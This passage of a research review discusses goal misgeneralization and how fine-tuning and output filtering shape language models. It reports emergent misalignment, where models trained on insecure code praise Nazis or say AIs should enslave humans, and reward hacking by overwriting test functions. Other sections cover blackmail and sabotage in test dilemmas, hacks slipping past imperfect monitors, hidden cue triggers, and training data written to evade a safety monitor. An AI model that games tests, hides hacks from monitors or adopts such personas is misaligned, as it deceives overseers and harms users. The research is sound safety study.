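| Total for a red ring | 20 | 100 |

In this simplified version, the agent would still prefer its old goal to the one it had just trained on. The ring shape also gains less value than the 80 it would have gained without the earlier training, because red already supplies part of the total. Brown and Young observed both effects. Old values persisted, and a feature shared by the two goals limited how much value new features gained.

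The full model, fitted only to agents trained on a single goal, also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. But a version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order accounted for only a small part of the variation. Each agent was trained with only one random seed, so it is unclear how much of an individual agent's behaviour was due to chance.

### Causal confusion in imitation

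Some AI safety researchers think goal misgeneralization results directly from causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes something that accompanies a cause for the cause itself. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes this problem in agents that learn by copying an expert. In its main example, a network learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light, which comes on when the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. When the dashboard is hidden during training, the network learns to brake for pedestrians.

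Suppose the expert brakes for 20 video frames at each stop, and the brake light is on in all but the first. A network that brakes only when the light is on would correctly predict 19 of the 20 braking frames. On the road, it would never start braking, because the light comes on only after the car brakes. The situation a moment earlier is a confounder because it affects both the light and the expert's next action.

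de Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to what the agent observed in two control tasks and three Atari games. The agents predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly but generally performed worse than agents without the extra information. The researchers also cite an earlier driving experiment. A network that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but it drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

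Their remedy uses a single network that can act on any assumption about which inputs cause the expert's actions. With n inputs there are 2^n such assumptions. To find the one that works best, the method tries some of them in the environment or asks the expert what to do in selected situations. In the two control tasks, it identified the true causes after tens of trial runs. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that the tests were simplified, with the misleading input added on purpose, and that the method needs access to the environment.

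Causal confusion is still a problem in robotics. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies robots in which a large model proposes an action and a small network learns to correct it from a human operator's interventions. The correction is the operator's action minus the proposed one. If the small network also receives the proposed action as an input, it can cancel that action and then has to learn the operator's whole action. Guo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to copying the operator directly, whatever the training data.

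They solve this by withholding the proposed action from the small network. Their full method raised a robot's success rate at plugging a connector into a socket from 10 to 53 per cent after two hours of human data, though that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding the action. They also note that the term is disputed, because one earlier paper attributes such failures to covariate shift caused by feedback from the agent's own actions.

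### Is goal misgeneralization just causal confusion?

CoinRun seems to support the claim, since the agent behaved as if reaching the end of the level caused the reward. But causal confusion and goal misgeneralization can occur separately. The car that waits for its own brake light to come on before braking mistakes an effect for a cause, but it fails to brake rather than competently pursuing another goal.

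An agent can also pursue the wrong goal without being wrong about causes. In the game with keys and chests, keys do open chests, and the agent's mistake was to keep collecting them after it had enough. The agent that chose the yellow gem may not have been wrong about causes either, because every rewarded object in its training was both yellow and a line. Langosco and colleagues call its choice goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines.

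Even in CoinRun, a single false belief about what causes reward doesn't fit the evidence well. If the whole agent had believed that reaching the wall caused the reward, it should have stopped there, but the actor kept going through the wall.

A better understanding of causes could even make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. If its model of what is rewarding is biased, a better model of the world would help it reach the wrong goal. Richens and Everitt proved that robust agents must learn causal models. Friedl and colleagues point out that the proof takes the agent's goal as given, so it doesn't rule out an agent that understands its environment perfectly and pursues something its developers didn't intend.

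### Training on the agent's worst levels

If agents learn the wrong goal because levels that separate the proxy goal from the true goal are rare, developers could focus training on those levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove when this works. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount C. On a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets in use.

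Ordinary training is meant to maximise the average return, which is the total reward with later rewards counting for less. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and training stops at any policy within ε of the best possible average. The first theorem shows that if α is no greater than ε, the policy may pursue the proxy once deployed and fall more than βC short of the best possible average. For example, a policy that loses 0.8 on each distinguishing level has an average loss of only 0.008 if those levels make up 1 per cent of training, but 0.72 if they make up 90 per cent of levels in deployment.

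The alternative is to minimise the agent's greatest regret, where

regret on a level = best possible return − the policy's return

An adversary, here an algorithm that chooses training levels, searches for those where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on them. The policy in the example would have a maximum regret of at least 0.8, however rare the distinguishing levels were. The second theorem shows that any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible also has an average return within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. Because the agent can observe which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on every level, so a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level.

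Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze games, two with cheese and one with keys and chests. Ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of levels to be distinguishing in two of the games and about 1 per cent in the third. In the game where the cheese was usually in a corner, every regret-based method they tried succeeded when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The best method created new levels by editing existing ones and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three games even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

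Developers usually can't calculate the best possible return exactly, so a more practical version of the method instead used the highest return the agent had achieved on a level. This version did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. An agent is unlikely to do well by chance on levels with few chests, so the method had trouble estimating how much better the agent could do there.

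The adversary also needs distinguishing levels to choose from. When the training levels included none, the level-editing method could prevent goal misgeneralization only if its edits could create some, as we would expect from the theory of selection. The theorems assume that the reward is correct on these unusual levels too, but the researchers note that it may not be in practice. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that solved the coin problem without any new reward information from the changed levels.

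### Language-model agents

The coin agent is still a standard example of goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to distinguish this problem from goal misspecification, in which the goal that developers or users give a model is itself an imperfect proxy for what they want.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model agent in a small game world that reliably fetched a key when it needed one to unlock a door. The researchers then tested the agent with a key that served no purpose, and their measure of its attraction to the key was 75 per cent. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

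Selection could explain such an association. Game designers have little reason to include a key that opens nothing, so text about games would contain few cases where finding a key doesn't help the player make progress. The researchers didn't test this explanation against the model's training data. Unlike the CoinRun agent, which could learn its goal only from training, the language model was given its goal in the prompt, but the useless key still influenced what it did.

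## What else does fine-tuning on a narrow curated dataset teach?

Developers often fine-tune a language model on a few thousand examples of a single task. The instructions and sources used to produce the examples can give every one of them traits beyond the task itself. The model may learn these traits along with the task and then show them in conversations about something else.

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on requests for simple Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. Owain Evans explains in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the users seemed to be novices and the answers never mentioned the flaws. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code.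 Asked for three thoughts about humans and AI, it sometimes replied that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. In other answers it gave dangerous advice or expressed admiration for the Nazis.

A model trained on secure code showed no such behaviour, so training on code was not enough to cause it. The model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, unlike a comparison model that the researchers had trained to accept them, so its training had not simply removed its safeguards.

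The effect also appeared when the training data consisted of number sequences instead of code. The researchers instructed a model to be evil, had it generate the sequences, and left the instructions out of the training data. Some of the numbers had bad associations, such as 666. A model trained on these sequences gave misaligned answers when the format of a question resembled the training data.

Reported rates of emergent misalignment vary between models and depend heavily on how researchers count misaligned answers. Evans describes GPT-4o as inconsistent and says that GPT-4.1, a later model, gave misaligned answers substantially more often. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. They classed 59.1 per cent of its answers as misaligned,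 but only 4.0 per cent after removing incoherent answers. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* cites rates of 4 to 6 per cent for a similar model, and objects that the most striking results came from selected questions or from formatting that resembled the training data. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual method overestimates the effect because it counts some kinds of answer that don't show a general change.

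The effect also occurs in coherent models, however. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reproduced it with new datasets, in models that gave coherent answers 99 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent in earlier work. Some of these models had only half a billion parameters.

### A shared source of task and persona

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. These models gave almost no misaligned answers to the test questions.

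Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain the difference with a causal diagram in which the curator's intent, C, causes both the task, T, and a persona, S. A persona is a character that a model can write as, such as a patient teacher or a malicious programmer. According to their account, the instructions behind the insecure code asked for subtle, hidden flaws, as if from someone who meant harm. Every example therefore combined the task with a malicious persona. If x is a prompt, y an answer and p a persona, the model's answers follow

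P(y|x) = Σ_p P(y|x, p) P(p|x)

Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to adopt the persona that the examples share. If this happens on every prompt, the persona will also affect answers that have nothing to do with code.

Bayes' rule illustrates why the request matters. Suppose the malicious persona starts with a probability of 0.1 per cent and would hide a flaw in its code 90 per cent of the time, while the ordinary assistant would do so 1 per cent of the time. One flawed answer raises the probability of the malicious persona to 8 per cent, and a second raises it to 89 per cent. But if the user had asked for flawed code, and the ordinary assistant also wrote it 90 per cent of the time, the probability would stay at 0.1 per cent. Fine-tuning doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but it should favour whichever persona makes the training answers more probable.

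The equation doesn't explain why the persona spreads to other subjects, since P(p|x) can differ for each prompt. Evans suggests that although the model needs to be malicious only when it answers requests for code, nothing in the training opposes a general change, because the dataset contains no examples of good behaviour on other subjects.

Like the medical team with its British spelling, the curator's intent is a shared source, not a collider. The task and the persona would be associated even if nobody left anything out, so there are no discarded examples to restore. Reweighting the examples can't separate the two either, because every example has both.

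The teaching control supports this account less directly than Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest. They say the curator's intent changed from malicious to educational, so the model learned an educator's persona. But the answers were the same in both datasets and only the requests differed, so any intent behind the code was the same too. The model must infer the persona from the request and the answer together. The flawed code is a collider, because either malice or an explicit request can cause it. An explicit request makes malice a less likely explanation, just as dirty teeth make a faulty immune response a less likely explanation for diseased gums.

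The control also turned out to produce misaligned answers to some prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset and then reworded the test questions to resemble it. The new questions mentioned preparing class materials and specified that the answer would contain no intentional errors. On average, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with almost none on the original questions or from a model trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, at 0.3 per cent. The GPT-4.1 result counts against the idea that training gave the model an educator's persona, because a classroom setting should have brought that persona out.

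### Keeping the persona out of the update

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used their account to design GRASP, a method that tries to teach a model the task without the persona. It doesn't require knowing in advance what the persona is. GRASP uses LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that freezes a network's original weights and trains a matrix of changes, ΔW, to add to each weight matrix.

Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into a sum of simple patterns, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength. When the input to that part of the network contains some of v, the pattern adds some of u to the output.

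GRASP begins with an ordinary fine-tune. For each matrix of changes, it records u and v for the strongest pattern, and then discards the fine-tuned model. It then fine-tunes the original model again on the same data. Before each update, it replaces the gradient g, which gives the direction of the proposed change, with

g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

The number uᵀgv measures how much of the recorded pattern the gradient contains, and the formula subtracts that much of the pattern. For example, if the pattern involves only the top-left entry of a two-by-two matrix, a gradient with rows (5, 1) and (2, 3) becomes one with rows (0, 1) and (2, 3). The method only stops training from adding to what the model represents along the recorded directions, so the model keeps what was already there. Some earlier methods instead erase a direction from the network's internal activity, which can harm performance on the task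 if the model was using that direction for something legitimate.

The strongest pattern is sure to match the persona only under certain assumptions. Every example must push the model towards the persona in the same direction, though the size of the push can vary. The push towards the task must be spread fairly evenly over many directions, as it might be if the insecure code contains many kinds of flaw. The average push towards the persona, α, must also be much larger than the average push towards the task, μ. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this is likely when the persona is surprising. The original model gave a low probability to malice behind every piece of code, so it has to change a lot to fit the data.

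If u_S and v_S are the persona's true directions and r is the number of directions that the task covers, they prove that

|u·u_S| × |v·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2μ/(α√r) − noise

A value of 1 is a perfect match. The noise shrinks as the dataset grows, but the middle term does not. If the push towards the persona is five times as large as the push towards the task, and r is 16, the match is at least 0.9 before subtracting the noise. If the push towards the persona is only half as large, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

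They tested GRASP on insecure code, bad medical advice and politically slanted financial posts. The rates of misaligned answers below exclude incoherent answers.

| Training data | Measure | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | – | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code | Flawed code, the intended task | 39.9% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | – | 2.7% | 0.5% |
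| Bad medical advice | Fit to the intended style, from 0 to 5 | – | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Right-leaning slant on other topics | 0.336 | 0.473 | 0.397 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Financial substance, from 0 to 5 | 1.69 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The insecure-code result is the strongest, because GRASP removed every misaligned answer while keeping 97 per cent of the increase in flawed code. When the researchers used labelled answers to find the persona's direction, misalignment returned to 3.3 per cent after a second pass through the data. The medical result rests on a fall from about 20 misaligned answers to 4, out of 800. Erasing the direction from the network's activity during training left more misaligned medical answers than GRASP did (1.3 per cent) but kept closer to the intended style (a score of 2.85). In the financial test, GRASP improved on ordinary fine-tuning,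 but the original model gave more substantial answers than the models trained with either method.

Unlike the other datasets, the financial one got its slant from selection rather than from a shared source. The researchers took posts about finance from Reddit, kept all 2,385 that leaned right, added 1,022 neutral ones and left out those that leaned left. Nobody had instructed the Reddit users to write with a slant. Training on these posts moved the model to the right on topics such as immigration and gun control. GRASP more than halved this shift, so we can't tell from its success whether an unwanted trait came from selection or from a curator's instructions.

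### Naming the trait in the prompt

If a persona spreads because nothing in the prompt explains it, then adding an explanation should limit the spread. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested this in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They began each training example with a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) that asked for the unwanted trait, then tested the model without that prompt. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish maths answers written in capital letters, using the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish". When tested without the prompt, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals.

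The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" sharply reduced emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code, though the model still wrote insecure code. The same prompt also reduced emergent misalignment from a dataset about reward hacking and from one about unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

This prediction comes from the idea that surprising traits cause large changes. In a simple logistic model, the push towards a persona with probability p is proportional to 1 − p. If an ordinary prompt gives the malicious persona a probability of 0.1 per cent, 1 − p is 0.999. If a prompt that calls for malice raises the probability to 95 per cent, 1 − p is only 0.05. The diagram of the curator's intent isn't enough to make this prediction, because the researchers added the prompt afterwards and changed none of the answers.

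Several results support this explanation. A prompt that described a model writing code but didn't mention flaws did not prevent emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues also taught a small model that Alice speaks German and Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice." The model still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the same training made it speak German as Bob. The prompt kept German from spreading to Bob only when the model already associated Alice with German.

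Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found that the more strongly a prompt brings out a trait before training, the less of that trait the model learns. In one case, a prompt brought out more of a trait than the training data contained, and training then reduced the trait.

Training a model on numbers written by another model with a preference for owls can pass on that preference. When Tan and colleagues did this, a prompt about hating owls prevented the transfer, but a prompt about loving birds did not. They suggest that the word "owl" mattered more than the prompt's meaning.

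The explanation also implies that an inoculated model should still show the trait when given its training prompt again. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this using a dataset that can make GPT-4.1 take on the persona of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the format of the training data. Most inoculated models rarely or never did so without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The persona also often appeared when the models were told never to adopt unexpected characters, which a theory based only on what a prompt means wouldn't predict.

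### Traits tied to a cue

If a persona spreads because nothing in the training data counters it, adding examples of good behaviour should confine it to prompts that resemble the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues found this when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data, at most about 2 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 43 per cent when a system prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string. With the same system prompt, it was still 31 per cent when only 20 per cent of the data was insecure code.

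A similar pattern appeared when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a dataset in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and no other recipe did. When fish recipes made up 20 per cent of the mixture, the model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The dataset had no safe fish recipes, so the model couldn't learn from it that fish and harm were separate.

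Adding clean data can even create a link between a cue and an unwanted trait where there was little or none before. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models on examples associated with an unwanted trait, and the models learned little or none of it. When the researchers added clean examples of the same task, the models showed the trait in response to a cue that had appeared only in the original examples. In one experiment, the cue was an inoculation prompt, and adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers with that prompt from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent.

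Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. If the task and the cue always appear together, it's impossible to tell from the data which of them goes with the trait. The model associates the trait mainly with the task, which is more prominent, so the trait doesn't appear in other conversations. The clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the cue as the better explanation. In the terms of selection theory, they supply a missing case that separates the two features. The association the model then learns is correct for its training data, but it makes the cue a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The regression doesn't explain everything, since one model could learn a trait without clean data when trained on enough of the original examples.

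A developer therefore can't always judge part of a dataset by training on that part alone. Inspecting the examples may not be enough either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write data meant to pass a safety monitor and still misalign a small research model. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts, mostly by using fiction and role-play.

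### Other explanations of emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* attributes the effect to how models learn. A model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but the paper finds that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. This addresses why the trait spreads, which the curator's intent doesn't explain. The two accounts are compatible, and either could explain why GRASP found one dominant direction in the weight changes.

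*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect as an erosion of the model's safety training, but that can't be the whole explanation. Evans reports that base models, which haven't had that training, also become misaligned, and at higher rates than chat models tested the same way. Erosion also doesn't explain why the fine-tuned chat model still refused most harmful requests.

Other evidence suggests that personas play a role but that the curator doesn't have to be malicious. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) produced the effect with reinforcement learning, where nobody has to write examples with harmful intent. The dataset of unpopular tastes didn't need a malicious author either, though Tan and colleagues suggest that the model perceived ill intent in those examples. A model may therefore learn a persona that the curator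 never had in mind.

*Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* proposes that a model infers a role from cues in its context and that several roles compete. This would explain why the same model gives both normal and misaligned answers, and why asking for a Python string can change its answers so much. It fits those results better than the idea that fine-tuning makes a single persona more probable on every prompt.

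Researchers could isolate the curator's intent with a comparison that none of these studies made. They would commission equally flawed code from two sources, one told to sabotage users and the other told only to work carelessly, and pair both sets with the same innocent requests. The sabotaged code should cause more misalignment if the intent leaves its own trace in the code, but the two sets should have the same effect if the model infers malice from the flaws alone.

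### Training that carries over well

The same mechanism can spread good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.

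The researchers then generated new answers using instructions about values such as honesty and transparency, and removed the instructions before training. These answers explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, and training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3 per cent. Betley and colleagues had made their number sequences the same way, using instructions to be evil that they left out of the training data. In both cases, a model learned something about the character behind the examples without seeing the instructions used to produce them.

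Training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice worked better still, even though these situations were quite unlike the tests. This dataset matched the best results from training on dilemmas while using about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment. Claude had finally rewritten each answer in the dataset to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. The users' questions were the same in both versions, so the difference came from how the answers handled them.

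In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what makes the stories effective, and they tested mainly small and medium-sized Claude models. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a dilemma had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its earlier safety training was partly tied to one persona.

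One of their system prompts, which described an assistant that would stop at nothing to achieve its goals, worked like inoculation in reverse. They report that training on well-behaved answers reduced misbehaviour more when this prompt came before the answers. The idea that surprising traits cause larger changes predicts this, because good behaviour is most surprising after such a prompt.

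## What happens when model outputs are filtered or ranked for training?

Developers train language models partly on text that models wrote, and they select this text in two common ways. One is to sample many outputs, check each one, such as by running tests on code, and train only on those that pass. The other is to have people or other models rank the outputs, train a reward model to predict the rankings, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

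Both methods are label-dependent because they select on the output that the model is learning to produce. Developers do this to make good outputs more common, but the selection also changes how common other traits are. As with document filters, a trait becomes more common if outputs with it pass the check more often than average, whether or not anyone meant to select for it. A check on final answers therefore removes bad reasoning only to the extent that the reasoning leads to bad answers.

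### Honest solutions that taught cheating

Reward hacking usually seems to need a check that rewards some hacks by mistake. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether a model could learn to hack from data that contained no hacks.

Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple coding problems, each with several test cases, one of which was wrong. One such test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating its input as a special case, which they counted as a hack. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. With this prompt, the model hacked 28 per cent of the time.

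The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and kept one honest answer if there was one. A language model judged which answers were hacks. The researchers then searched the kept answers by hand and removed two or three hacks it had missed, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt but with the reasoning that came before each solution.

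The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on held-out problems. A model trained on honest answers with the system prompt left in place hacked less often than the original. Unlike in CoinRun, the training and test problems came from the same distribution.

The researchers also trained models only on hacks. With the system prompt left in, this led to only slightly more hacking than training on honest answers with the prompt deleted. That comparison understates the effect of training on hacks, because a training prompt that asks for hacks works like inoculation prompting and limits how far they spread. Training on hacks with the prompt deleted led to the most hacking.

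The kept reasoning probably explains the main result. Half of it mentioned the test cases, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent pointed out that one was wrong. In the problem about the smallest number, the model considered adding a condition to work around the wrong test, but then wrote a correct program. In another case, it wrote in its reasoning that it would alter its answer to fit the tests, but its code was also correct. Most of the reasoning was less suspicious than this. The researchers judged two of ten randomly drawn examples suspicious and one borderline.

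The filter probably made reasoning about the tests less common, but not rare enough to keep the model from learning it. Suppose that 28 of every 100 answers were hacks, all containing such reasoning, and that half of the 72 honest answers contained it too. It would then appear in 64 per cent of all answers and 50 per cent of the kept ones. Without a prompt about passing tests, the original model might have reasoned this way in only 10 per cent of its answers, so training on the kept answers would still teach it to do so far more often. In the terms of selection theory, the deleted prompt is a shared source that gave the examples an unwanted trait, which the filter only partly removed.

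### Reasoning or filtering?

Azarbal and colleagues' explanation is that training reinforces the reasoning as well as the result. Fine-tuning makes every word of a kept answer more probable, including the reasoning, but the filter selected answers only by whether the final program was a hack.

A rival explanation gives the filter a larger role. On problems with no easy hack, even a model intent on passing the tests can do little more than talk about hacking. A filter that removes hacks keeps those answers and discards many from problems that are easy to hack. Whether an answer is a hack is a collider, because it depends on both how hack-minded the reasoning is and how easy the problem is to hack. Among honest answers, hack-minded reasoning will therefore tend to come from problems that were hard to hack. The data would then contain many answers whose reasoning shows an intention to hack,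 but few in which the model declined an easy hack.

The sampling method makes this explanation less likely. If the model hacked a problem 90 per cent of the time, ten attempts would still have a 65 per cent chance of including at least one honest answer. Many tempting problems should therefore have stayed in the dataset. The filter may still have favoured particular kinds of reasoning within each problem.

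Several comparisons that the original experiment did not include would help to separate the explanations. Researchers could delete the reasoning and train on the code alone, or rewrite the reasoning to leave out the tests. If the effect comes from the reasoning, either change should remove most of it. They could also select, for each problem, an honest answer that doesn't mention the tests. Azarbal predicted that if this halved the number of mentions, the effect would shrink by about 40 per cent in GPT-4o-mini and 70 per cent in other models. To test the role of the filter, they could train one model on problems that are easy to hack and another on problems that are hard to hack, with the same number of mentions of the tests in each set. Under the rival explanation, the second model should hack more.

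Azarbal and colleagues also trained GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1 on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in the two GPT-4.1 models, which already hacked often before training. In every model, deleting the system prompt led to more hacking than keeping it. The effect therefore can't come entirely from hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up from its own writing, though such patterns might explain why the effect was largest in GPT-4o-mini.

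Training on the same data can make one model hack more and another hack less if it changes both how often a model considers hacking and how often it then goes through with it. Suppose one model considers hacking in 10 per cent of its answers and another in 90 per cent, and each goes through with it half the time. They hack in 5 and 45 per cent of their answers. If training brings both models to consider hacking in 40 per cent of their answers and go through with it in a quarter of those, both will hack in 10 per cent of their answers, so the first model's rate rises and the second's falls.

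Thinking about reward doesn't always lead to hacking, as Hu and colleagues found with documents claiming that Claude never hacks rewards. The conclusion a model reaches may matter more than whether it thinks about reward, so it would be useful to compare answers that explicitly reject a hack with answers that merely drop the idea.

Penalising the reasoning itself may only hide it. In a small training run, such pressure reduced hacking-related terms by 61 per cent, but the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

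Azarbal and colleagues tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They say their procedure is almost certainly not why leading models hack today, since developers have no reason to ask for hacks and then delete the request. They worry that other kinds of training might also make a model think about hacking more, in which case even a perfect detector of hacks wouldn't be enough.

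### Screening hacks or penalising them

Accurate detectors did work in a different setting. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve programming problems. A function called run_tests() checked each answer, but the model could replace it by defining its own function with the same name. The prompt mentioned run_tests() but not this loophole.

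Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of its answers. In every run it found the loophole within about 100 steps. By the end, 79 per cent of its answers were hacks, and another 14 per cent solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function.

The researchers compared two ways of using a monitor that flags hacks. Screening leaves flagged answers out of training, while penalising keeps them in but lowers their reward. The training method compares several answers to the same problem and makes those with above-average reward more likely. A correct answer earned 3 points, plus 0.5 for using the right format. Suppose the model writes one correct answer, one hack and two wrong answers, all in the right format. Ignoring a scaling step, the push on each answer is its reward minus the average:

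| Answer | Hack undetected | Hack screened out | Hack penalised by 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1.5 | +2 | +2.25 |
| Hack | +1.5 | 0 | −0.75 |
| Each wrong answer | −1.5 | −1 | −0.75 |

With screening, training neither encourages nor discourages the hack. With a perfect monitor, penalties kept hacking at about zero and screening kept it to 0.9 per cent. Models trained either way solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which surprised the researchers.

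The small rise under screening resembles the result with perfect labels. The monitor flagged an answer only if the solution was wrong, so correct answers that also replaced the test function stayed in the training data. Replacing the function became more common even while the monitor removed every actual hack. Penalties also discouraged replacing the function, since the hacks they punished did so too.

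A monitor that misses some hacks can leave hacking worthwhile. If it misses one hack in ten, a hack earns 0.5 points when caught and 3.5 when missed, or 0.8 on average. An ordinary wrong answer earns 0.5, so a model that can't solve a problem still gains by hacking. If we ignore false alarms, the penalty would have to exceed 3.33 points to remove this advantage. With a simulated monitor that was right 90 per cent of the time, one of the three penalised runs learned to hack.

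Accuracy alone didn't determine how well a monitor worked. A probe, which detects hacks from the model's internal activity, was about 80 per cent accurate during training, but penalties based on it prevented hacking in all three runs. Another language model, used as a judge, was right about half the time, though it caught roughly 85 to 95 per cent of hacks. Penalties based on its verdicts still kept hacking low, but when the verdicts were used for screening, the model learned to hack in two of three runs. Both uses made the model worse at programming, because the judge flagged so many answers that weren't hacks.

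Screening can also concentrate the hacks that a monitor misses. In one run, the monitor came to reject more than half the answers. Since correct answers were rare, the missed hacks made up most of the highly rewarded answers that remained, and hacking spread quickly. In another run, the model's answers became much longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. Training may have favoured length because it helped hacks get past the judge, but the researchers had too few runs to be sure.

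The result plausibly differs from the perfect-labels experiment because the Qwen model had the same prompt when it wrote an answer and when it trained on that answer, so no hidden instruction shaped the data. The researchers had also switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, which left less reasoning for training to reinforce. The later paper adds a medical-conversation task that partly rewards flattery. The paper's best methods matched the performance of models trained without a loophole and didn't significantly increase hacking, but results varied between runs.

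These effects may also vary between model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn to hack across about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks. After fine-tuning on some exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used new ones much more readily. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help explain such differences.

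### How few hacks are enough

If hacks can pass the check used to filter outputs, the filter selects in their favour. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using a number game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test. It can solve the puzzle, or cheat by changing the target or rewriting the test. Because the true answer is easy to verify, the researchers could count hacks exactly.

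In one experiment, researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. The model sometimes cheated without being asked to when it couldn't solve a problem, and these hacks made up 1.2 per cent of the kept examples. The filter hardly changed that share, because nearly every solution passed. Filtering would raise the share more on harder problems. If a model honestly solved 10 per cent of them and cheated on 1 per cent, hacks would make up 9 per cent of the examples that passed.

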